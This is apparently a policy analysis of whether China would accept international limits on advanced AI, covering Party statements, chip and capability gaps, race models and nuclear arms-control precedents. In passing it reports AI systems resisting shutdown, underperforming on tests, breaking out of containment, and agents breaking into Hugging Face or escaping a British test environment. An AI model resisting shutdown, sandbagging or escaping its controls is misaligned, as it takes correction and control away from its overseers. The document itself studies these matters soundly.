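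In the unitary model, where the national leadership decides, the danger is that it will order Chinese regulators to stop enforcing the treaty. Reforming the regulators would not remove this danger, because they would be obeying orders.

The exercise suggests replacing regulatory independence with technical competence and outside checks. China's civil nuclear industry already works roughly this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities alongside Chinese agencies under Party-led ministries. The Party committees inside technology companies could also enforce limits, if their superiors wanted them to. Plan A relies on foreign auditors and chip records from the start, so it depends less on honest Chinese regulators than *A Narrow Path* does. Plan A would still need local officials to report where the old chips are.

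### Speed, reversals and compliance

If China behaves as a unitary actor, it can accept a good offer within days. Under the bureaucratic model, talks start slowly and early agreements are modest, because each agency tries to remove whatever would hurt it. Preparations for the September 2026 dialogue looked bureaucratic. A source told Reuters in July that Beijing would need about a month of internal consultation to decide which ministry officials would take part (Quartz, 2026).

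Reversals are harder to predict. If China acted as a single decision-maker, it would leave an agreement as soon as staying did it more harm than good. Bureaucracies change course more slowly, because people have built careers and budgets around the existing policy. China's zero-Covid policy showed both patterns. Local officials enforced it for almost three years at enormous cost, and then the leadership abandoned most of it within a few weeks in late 2022, after protests and amid economic trouble. A limit on AI might likewise outlast the reasons for it and then end with little warning.

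The models differ most over compliance. In the unitary model, a hidden data centre means that Beijing has decided to cheat. *AI 2040* treats cheating this way, with the Party itself building the secret site. In the bureaucratic model, a province or a company may have hidden the chips from Beijing as well as from Washington. American inspectors who found 20,000 undeclared chips in Guizhou would need to know who had hidden them before their president made any threats. An honest mistake about who cheated is more dangerous under Plan A because the plan has no dispute procedure.

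Officials can also do more than an order requires. In 2021 several local governments cut off electricity to factories to meet energy-saving targets. After an order from Xi to limit AI, local officials might shut down harmless data centres to be safe, and the companies' complaints could turn Beijing against the agreement.

The single-leader model is a fair simplification in a crisis if the question reaches Xi personally, there is too little time for agencies to negotiate, and a few people can carry out the order. A decision to accept a six-month halt at a handful of large data centres could meet all three conditions. Most of what the General Secretary does in the last months of 2027 in *AI 2027* could too, including his offer of concessions for a pause. The scenario's later treaty, under which China replaces its chips with new ones, fails the last condition because thousands of people would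 have to find and surrender hardware. The model fits Plan A's opening bargain much better than the eleven years of inspections that follow.

Even in a crisis, the leader depends on what his subordinates tell him. Police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who warned colleagues about a new virus at the end of 2019. If a Chinese AI company's model escaped its controls, the company and the city that had paid for its data centre would have similar reasons to keep quiet. An accident might change Beijing's mind about AI, as Kokotajlo suggests, but a public accident in America would probably do so more reliably than one in China that local officials had hidden.

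## How do Party leaders see the dangers of AI?

In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary suddenly becomes afraid of AI in November 2027. Kokotajlo doubted in July 2026 that China's real leaders took the risk of losing control of AI very seriously yet.

Official texts show a more gradual change. China's ambassador to the United Nations warned in 2023 that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". A year later, regulators described how AI might compete with humans for control. Xi spoke of loss of control in July 2026, and a Party journal discussed the survival of humanity that November. But neither proposed slowing AI down, and both also discussed other risks.

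Xi's words matter most because other officials have to repeat them and act on them. He says little about what might go wrong with AI, and the details come from people well below him in rank.

### What Xi and Ding have said

On 25 April 2025, Xi addressed a Politburo study session, where members first hear a lecture from an outside expert. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. These remarks take up one paragraph near the end of a long report, which gives much more space to China's "gaps and deficiencies" in basic theory and core technology, and to the chips and software the country would need to get ahead.

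Xi was addressing the people whose support any serious limit on AI would need, so the session is better evidence of his priorities than a speech to foreigners. He wanted them to worry about AI and also to win the competition over it, and he mentioned no conflict between these aims.

Xi went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, though his remedies had hardly changed since the study session. He said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control". In the next sentence he turned to Washington, without naming it, and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials often use about American export controls. He repeated the line about human control when he visited Washington in September,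 but Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down.

Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious threat that people ignore. He wanted the United Nations to lead the work on rules. His reasoning is close to that of *AI 2040*, in which much of the danger from AI comes from racing. But in the passage quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements, he doesn't describe the disaster he has in mind or offer any restraint by China.

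### A framework that grew more specific

The AI Safety Governance Framework is less authoritative but much more concrete. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes it under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator. It advises companies and regulators and carries no penalties of its own. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the first two versions, and MIRI quotes the third.

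| Version | What it adds on loss of control |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The drafters say only that they cannot rule this out. |
| September 2025 | AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. Preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance. |
| September 2026 | AI already shows a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", or AI that improves AI. The listed risks include disobedience and deception, and the drafters discuss industry reports of models resisting shutdown, underperforming on tests and breaking out of containment. |

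An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle added in 2025 was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. By 2026 the drafters treated part of the danger as already under way. In response, they asked for "attention and vigilance", which does not commit anyone to any action.

### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published the bluntest warning so far on 16 November 2026. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), appeared under the name Qing Yuan. The author first warns of deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake. More alarming, the author writes, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at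 odds with what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion") loosely to mean a burst of progress. It also notes that the essay came out three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, so its editors may have had the summit in mind.

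The sentence about human survival was no slip, at least. A shorter article on *Qiushi*'s website repeated it 11 days later.

The proposals are much milder than the warning. The author says countries should begin with low-sensitivity subjects, such as weather alerts, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. The author also wants safety red lines but doesn't say where to draw them. Someone who believed that AI might soon threaten humanity would surely want stronger measures. The author's view of geopolitics partly explains this. The author thinks rivalry between countries has put a broad agreement out of reach for now, and blames export controls for much of the mistrust.

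### What "loss of control" covers

In Chinese official texts, loss of control (失控) can mean ordinary misbehaviour by an AI system. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software flaws. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and the user should keep the final say over its decisions. An agent that deleted a company's files without permission would be out of control in this sense.

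The Framework and the *Qiushi* essay describe loss of control as AI gaining power and acting against people. The 2026 Framework also raises the possibility that AI as a whole will develop faster than humans can anticipate. In May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the state security ministry, argued that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

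Xi has not said which of these he means, so a joint statement on preventing loss of control could commit Beijing to a ceiling on AI, or to little more than better ways of shutting down office software.

Translation adds to the uncertainty. The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", and the official English version of Xi's Shanghai speech uses both. An American negotiator who hears that China cares about AI safety might think of rogue models, while the Chinese official is thinking partly of hackers, hostile propaganda and protests.

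### Other fears

The officials who protect the Party's rule put political stability first. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), his main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could destroy social stability, followed by cyberattacks that harvest sensitive data. He didn't mention human extinction. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that ideological control and the security of the regime are central to Beijing's idea of AI safety. China can pursue both through its own censorship and regulation, without a treaty.

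Party leaders pay less attention to AI's effect on employment. Neither of Xi's two speeches, as published, mentions people losing their jobs to AI. The subject can be discussed publicly, though, and Wang notes that Chinese media widely covered a court ruling that a company could not dismiss a worker because AI had taken over his job. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, thinks China might be the first country to face the labour-market effects of spreading AI so quickly. Large job losses would give the leadership a reason to slow the use of AI in offices and factories, but limiting the capabilities of the most advanced models would do little about those losses.

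Dependence on foreigners was prominent in Xi's remarks to the Politburo. In Xinhua's English report, he wants AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", meaning that humans can control it, and an "independent, controllable" base of chips and software, meaning that China controls what the AI runs on. If China accepted limits on AI in exchange for being able to buy American chips, the deal could help with the first aim but set back the second.

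In his essay, Chen also described a more immediate foreign danger, naming two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A minister who believes this could want an agreement that restrains such models, or he could equally want Chinese companies to build their own as fast as possible.

Some in the industry think Chinese AI is too far behind to be dangerous yet. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether it was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. Here the fear of falling behind competes with the fear of losing control and also makes that second fear seem premature.

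Beijing's reaction to American calls for a slowdown shows how these fears interact. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that some Chinese media covered this but the government made no statement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for a slowdown that also called for tighter chip controls on China. Within days, the foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", and the Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

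Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that officials were mostly attacking what Amodei had written about China. The earlier silence supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that officials agreed with a slowdown. A proposal that treated the two countries alike would be a fairer test of what Beijing thinks about slowing down.

### From what AI says to what it does

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that AI safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still entangled with geopolitical competition. China's first rules for chatbots dealt largely with forbidden or false content. According to Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, officials now worry more about what a system can do, since AI agents can act by themselves. The guidelines of May 2026 fit this account well.

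Chinese research has moved the same way. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia's annual report, cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). This is good evidence that Chinese researchers have become more interested in safety, but it doesn't show whether safety's share of all AI research grew or whether the Politburo takes the danger seriously.

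Company practice is weaker. Concordia found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. Anthropic cited an earlier figure of three of 13. The two counts cover different groups of companies and may define a safety test differently, so the apparent improvement is uncertain. In both counts, at least half of the developers had published no such results.

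Kokotajlo hopes that accidents will change minds in Beijing. An early test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 24 July, *Qiushi*'s website carried *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary by Zhong Yan. It explains how an AI with no ill will can do harm by pursuing a goal too single-mindedly, and reports a growing view that loss of control is a real risk. But Zhong blames America's market-led approach for the break-in and insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer.

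An American accident can make Chinese officials both more worried about AI and more confident in their own way of governing it. An accident with a Chinese model would be harder to reconcile with that confidence. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a British government testing environment, though that caused much less alarm than an attack on a real company.

### How much is the talk worth?

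Warnings are easy to give, especially to foreigners, and a government with no fear of AI might give the same speeches to look more responsible than Washington. Xi's audience in Shanghai included many guests from developing countries, and an analyst at the conference told Fortune (2026) that Xi's speech could signal to them that China was a reliable partner. Ding was speaking to foreign business leaders and politicians at Davos.

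This objection is weaker for texts that Chinese officials read. Xi told the Politburo about unprecedented risks, regulators wrote the Framework for Chinese companies, and the Party uses the journal *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its members. The boldest language about human survival appeared in a *Qiushi* essay. However, the essay was about global governance, so its author may have expected foreign readers too.

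MIRI's collection warrants more caution, because MIRI campaigns for an international halt and has an interest in showing that China would join one. Its quotations from the Shanghai speech match the official English text, but the selection is one-sided. It includes Xi's call for human control and leaves out the sentence about national security that follows. MIRI updated the collection on 13 October 2026, a month after the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark, but did not add it. The collection also mixes statements by officials with statements by scientists who speak for themselves.

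Censorship makes the lack of public opposition to AI in China poor evidence that people are content with it. Wang describes how the authorities deleted a law professor's posts about state surveillance and removed articles arguing for access to foreign AI tools. A warning in the Party press also does not necessarily show that leaders' views have changed, because commentators have their own reasons to write. SOAS (2026) cautions against treating Chinese expert views as a coherent signal of Beijing's intentions.

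But editors do allow some discussion of slowing down. People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, printed an interview in which a Chinese scientist said it was better to slow the pace a little and get safety right. In October, a state-run news site republished an interview with a French AI safety advocate, who spoke of a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and said the race had to slow down (Zhang 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*). The authorities evidently don't treat the idea as dangerous, so Xi could take it up later without contradicting his own propaganda.

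Outsiders would learn more from actions than from statements, as a rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose an observer puts the chance that China's leaders are worried enough to accept costly limits at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. If worried leaders would be twice as likely as unworried ones to let *Qiushi* publish its essay, its publication raises the odds to 2 to 3, or 40 percent. If worried leaders would be ten times as likely to block a major Chinese model on safety grounds, a block would raise the original odds to 10 to 3, or about 77 percent. Blocking a model would be stronger evidence because an unworried government has little reason to hurt one of its best companies.

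### Actions that would be harder to fake

A binding threshold would be the clearest sign that Party leaders take these dangers seriously. The state could require a company to stop training, or get permission to continue, once its model could improve itself or evade its controls. Officials have already written thresholds into the draft export rules, but those govern the transfer of technology abroad, not its safety. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", only weeks after the Framework urged vigilance about this trend. Regulators could begin to act on that warning by making Zhipu prove, before training starts, that it can keep such a model under control.

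Halting a model's release would also be persuasive evidence that Beijing is worried about loss of control, particularly if American companies kept releasing comparable models. Beijing has hurt its own companies for other reasons, as when it turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, but it has not visibly done so over loss of control. Two months after Kimi K3's escape in the British test, the draft export rules exempted the published version of the model.

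Spending on AI safety would be a weaker sign, but an easier one for Beijing to give. In Shanghai, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but announced no spending on keeping advanced AI under control. Beijing could fund the association that serves as China's AI safety institute, which faces substantial difficulties at home, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It could also guarantee safety researchers a share of the country's scarce chips. That would be a stronger sign than money, because Alibaba and DeepSeek couldn't use those chips to train new models.

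The timing of any such step would matter too. If the government imposed strict rules once it felt China had caught up, that would fit the cycle of tightening and loosening that Singer and Sheehan (2025) trace in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. Fear of AI would be a much more likely reason if officials put a safety threshold for training into the promised AI law while they still thought China was behind.

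## Does being behind make a state more willing to accept limits?

Most scenario authors expect Party leaders to accept limits because they fear losing the race, though fear of AI itself could also lead them to do so. In *AI 2027*, Beijing asks for a treaty because it is losing, and in Plan A it signs because it prefers an enforced tie to defeat. The same reasoning applies to any trailing state, which gains by calling off a race it will probably lose.

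Other analysts argue that being behind can make a state less willing to accept limits. A freeze can make a temporary disadvantage permanent, so a state that expects to catch up would do better to keep going. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy in President Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that no effective agreement is possible while Beijing believes it can catch up and doesn't fear American reprisals for breaking its word.

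Each argument holds for some agreements. Beijing's willingness to accept an agreement should depend on how far behind or ahead it expects to be in a few years, and on whether the agreement would close the gap or preserve it.

### How far behind is China?

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, using customs and production data, that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *AI 2027* had projected a similar Chinese share, 12 percent, for mid-2026. The gap between individual sites can be even larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

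Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. If the rest of the estimate is right, China's total was between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, a practice American rules generally allow.

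The gap in new chips will probably widen. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's could fall from under 4 percent in 2026 to around 1 percent in 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. By then, Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about a hundred to one. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China will make that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

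American policy could quickly narrow China's deficit in computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million H200 chips sold to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than Chinese factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Beijing largely turned those chips down, so part of the deficit is its own choice.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones are less settled. Epoch AI finds that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's test centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

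Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one comparison of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the leaders at hacking tasks. Zvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was six months behind overall, and at least four months.

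Of the figures published since then, some suggest a small gap and others a larger one. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a possible lag of up to nine months. Both can be right, because a small difference in test scores may take many months to close. A reasonable range for the lag is four to nine months, depending a good deal on which skills the testers choose.

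Beijing's expectations matter more than any of these numbers, but the evidence about them conflicts. At a Beijing summit, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned at the same summit that the gap might be widening. Both spoke before Kimi K3 came out. McGuire, however, says China believes it can overcome its lag. Executives have a reason to complain about chip shortages, and state media have a reason to sound confident, so neither reliably shows what the Politburo thinks.

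### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 100 to either country, losing it safely is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100. If they race, a catastrophe happens with probability *r*. A country with probability *p* of winning can then expect racing to be worth:

100*p*(1 − *r*) − 100*r*

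A deal removes the risk and gives the country a value *D*. The country should accept if *D* is at least as large as the value of racing, which means that:

*r* ≥ (100*p* − *D*) / (100*p* + 100)

| Country | Expected chance of winning | Value of the deal | Risk of catastrophe needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 80% | 50 | About 17% |
| Trailing state, expects to stay behind | 20% | 50 | None |
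| Trailing state, expects to stay behind | 20% | 30 | None |
| Trailing state, expects to catch up | 50% | 50 | None |
| Trailing state, expects to catch up | 50% | 30 | About 13% |

If the deal splits the prize equally, only the leader needs persuading. This is the situation in *AI 2027*. The trailing state refuses only if it both expects to catch up and is offered less than an equal share, as in the last row.

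The two countries may also disagree about how likely each is to win. If the leader puts its own chance at 80 percent and the trailing state puts its own at 50 percent, the estimates add up to 130 percent, and no division of the prize can satisfy both unless *r* is at least about 9 percent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that different parties will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power in AI because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

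The example also assumes that both countries want the same prize, which is doubtful if Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, as Chan argues. Suppose Beijing valued superintelligence at 20 instead of 100, and counted admitting foreign inspectors as a loss of 10. A deal that gave it half the prize would then be worth nothing to it. Racing with a 20 percent chance of winning would be worth 4 if there were no danger, so Beijing would accept the deal only if it feared AI. A small fear might be enough, since Beijing would change its mind once it put the risk of catastrophe at about 4 percent.

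### A pause that preserves the gap

An equal split is generous to the trailing state. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a pause that gives it much less, because the two countries keep their relative positions during the pause and the leader remains more likely to win eventually. They aim to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each country's own interest, and in their model it does under some conditions.

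Each country chooses to race or to pause. Racing increases its speed but brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. The result depends on *C*, the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. If the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence can be built, their formula says that the trailing state will join a pause when:

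*C* ≥ 5.18*P* − 1

Here *P* is the leader's chance of winning if both countries pause. The leader's condition is the same, with the trailing state's chance of winning in place of *P*.

| Leader's chance of winning | *C* needed by the trailing state | *C* needed by the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal position) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 3.7 | None |

These results reverse the ones in the first table. With an 80 percent chance of winning, the leader would pause for almost any fear of catastrophe, because it gives up very little by pausing. The trailing state would pause only if it thought a catastrophe was more than three times as bad as winning is good. It would also be strongly tempted to cheat, since racing while the leader paused would raise its chance of winning from 20 to about 53 percent.

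A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the trailing state's threshold in the 80 percent case would fall from 3.1 to 1.9. Equality also helps. Two equal countries would both keep to a pause at *C* = 1.6, but a race would also be stable until *C* reaches about 8.9, because neither would want to stop alone. Roussel and colleagues therefore treat much of this range as a problem of trust.

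They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence is mostly Western: open letters, American opinion polls, an executive order by Biden and a British summit. China did sign the declaration at that summit, but none of this shows how much harm the Politburo expects from loss of control (*C*). The Politburo's view matters because, when China is behind, China's threshold determines whether a pause holds.

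MIRI's proposed halt resembles this pause. Plan A is closer to an equal split, although China's share would be worth less than half if the United States kept its lead in compute.

### What trailing states did about nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union turned down the first serious offer of nuclear control when it had no bomb. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with the mines. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its handful of bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first.

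Stalin had started a crash programme the previous August and had good reason to think it would succeed. Baruch's plan would have required him to open his country to inspectors and stop his programme while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make them. This matches the last row of the first table, in which a state expects to catch up and the deal offers it less than equality. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

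A more exact test came in January 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and Moscow rejected the idea. After building missiles for eight years, Moscow accepted a freeze of this kind in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal. The freeze left it with 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, against 1,054 for the United States, which was still ahead in warheads and bombers.

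By contrast, the Soviet Union became more willing to limit missile defence as the American programme advanced. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin dismissed the idea in 1967, when his country was building a system around Moscow. Two years later the US Senate narrowly approved an American system, Safeguard, and by the end of 1970 Soviet negotiators were proposing a treaty on missile defence alone. Soviet strategists may also have come to doubt that defences would work, but the timing suggests that the Soviet government, though not yet behind in what it had built, expected the Americans to pull ahead and wanted to stop the contest.

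China has so far done what the Soviet Union did in 1964. When the first Trump administration pressed it to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, the Chinese official Fu Cong said in July 2020 that China would gladly take part once the Americans had cut their arsenal to its level. The Pentagon then estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads, while the United States had about 3,750 in its stockpile. By 2024 the Pentagon's estimate for China had passed 600.

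China may have refused because it planned to expand, but a small arsenal also gives a state a reason to avoid inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the openness needed to prove compliance with an agreement often exposes a state to attack. They find this problem in the Cold War, in the rivalries between the world wars and in Iraq after 1991. The weaker side usually has more to lose from openness. If inspectors learned where a few dozen Chinese missiles were, an attacker might hope to destroy them all, whereas the United States could lose hundreds and still retaliate.

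### Why China signed the test ban

China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 is the strongest evidence against the view that trailing states refuse a freeze. China had carried out 45 tests, and the United States more than 1,000. A ban would favour the United States, which had more test data and better computers for simulating explosions.

In 1986 Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, two of China's most senior nuclear weapons designers, warned the leadership that the Americans and Soviets had nearly perfected their warheads and might now stop testing to hold others back. They urged China to test faster while it could. China kept testing after the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped, and carried out its last explosion on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

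Opinion in Beijing was still divided, as the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston describes in *Social States* (2008). The military and the weapons laboratories had reasons to want more tests, while diplomats worried about how China would look if it stayed out of a treaty that most of the world supported. Johnston concludes that the treaty constrained China's weapons programme and brought it little material benefit, and that China signed largely out of concern for its image. Chinese negotiators did win one protection, a rule that an on-site inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. China stopped testing but has never ratified the treaty.

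China accepted a freeze on weapons tests while it was still well behind, but only after it had finished the tests it needed most. Beijing might similarly accept a limit on AI that left American models ahead, once Chinese models were good enough for its purposes. It would probably push hard for progress just before signing, as the weapons designers did.

### Would tighter chip controls help?

McGuire thinks China would be more willing to accept limits if it were further behind. He wants the United States to close the loopholes in its export controls and extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that if China saw a wide and growing gap and regarded American AI as a serious threat, it would welcome talks that put even modest limits on the United States. He thinks China would also be more likely to comply, because the United States could use its better models to detect cheating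 and China would fear the response.

The first table supports part of this, since a trailing state that stops expecting to catch up will accept a deal worth only 30. Soviet behaviour on missile defence also suggests that a country may seek limits when it sees a rival pulling ahead. But controls have to change what Beijing expects over the whole period it cares about, and they may not do so. Epoch AI describes Huawei's long-term plan to make up for its weaker chips by stacking circuits vertically, with the first such AI chip due in 2030. A leader who thinks superintelligence is ten years away could decide to wait despite Huawei's very poor figures for 2028.

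McGuire's own history of arms control also gives his policy little support. He notes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis, then agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months. The United States had been far ahead throughout the period before the crisis. Fear of war seems to have led to these agreements, and the test ban still let both sides improve their weapons through underground tests. McGuire considers waiting for a similar shock over AI and sensibly rejects it as a gamble on disaster, but his history is better evidence that a shock leads to agreement than that pressure does.

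Greater pressure could also make a state fearful enough to go to war rather than accept limits. Rendall and colleagues observe that states which feared a rival's decisive advantage have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. They doubt that a war over AI is likely at present, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but they worry about a crisis over Taiwan. They see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and would prefer that Washington avoid provoking it.

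Controls also affect Washington's willingness to accept limits. In the first table, when the leader's chance of winning rises from 80 to 90 percent, the minimum risk of catastrophe at which it will accept an equal split rises from 17 to 21 percent. An American president with a two-year lead might see no reason to talk.

On the other hand, a pause would be safer for the United States if China had few chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a trailing state that is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the trailing state gets less from those ideas as the gap closes, and it needs 12 months to catch up. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

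Chip controls give the leader more time to respond, but this benefit doesn't last indefinitely. Both countries' compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project could catch up. In Gan's main example, the agreement becomes too expensive to police after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, still far short of the five-year pause in Plan A. Gan takes several key inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so these durations illustrate how the factors interact and are not forecasts. He also counts only the resources used for monitoring and leaves out the risk, described by Coe and Vaynman, that monitoring exposes secrets.

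Tighter export controls would therefore make Beijing more willing to sign a deal that held American and Chinese AI to the same ceiling, provided it believed it couldn't catch up without one, but less willing to accept a pause that left the gap in place. In Roussel and colleagues' model, increasing the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent raises the trailing state's threshold from 3.1 to 3.7. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so Beijing would have to accept limits on its models while Washington kept limiting its chips.

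## What would Beijing ask for in return?

Beijing is unlikely to accept such an arrangement without getting something in return. Chinese officials often say what they want from Washington on AI, but rarely what they would give for it. They call the chip controls unfair and demand an end to them, without offering to cap Chinese models in exchange. Any list of their terms therefore has to be partly inferred.

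The table grades the evidence for each demand. A demand is "stated" if the government, or state media close to it, has made it in public, and "practice" if China has acted on it in earlier dealings with Washington. The other demands are inferences, mostly by analysts.

| Likely demand | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from chip export controls | Stated, practice | Ministry statements; China's approach to the Geneva talks |
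| No sanctions or blacklists for Chinese AI companies | Stated | Ministry statements in 2026 |
| Equal standing in setting the rules | Stated | State media, August and October 2026 |
| A central role for the United Nations, and room for China's own AI organisation | Stated | Action Plan of July 2025 for the UN; a separate Chinese proposal that month for the organisation |
| Technology sharing with developing countries | Stated | Action Plan of July 2025 |
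| Protection for open-weight models | Stated in general terms | Action Plan; commerce ministry |
| Access to American cybersecurity models | Practice | Unsuccessful requests in 2026 |
| No scrutiny of domestic political controls | Inference | Official language on sovereignty |
| Concessions on Taiwan | Practice in nuclear talks, inference for AI | Suspension of talks in July 2024 |

### A programme for the whole world

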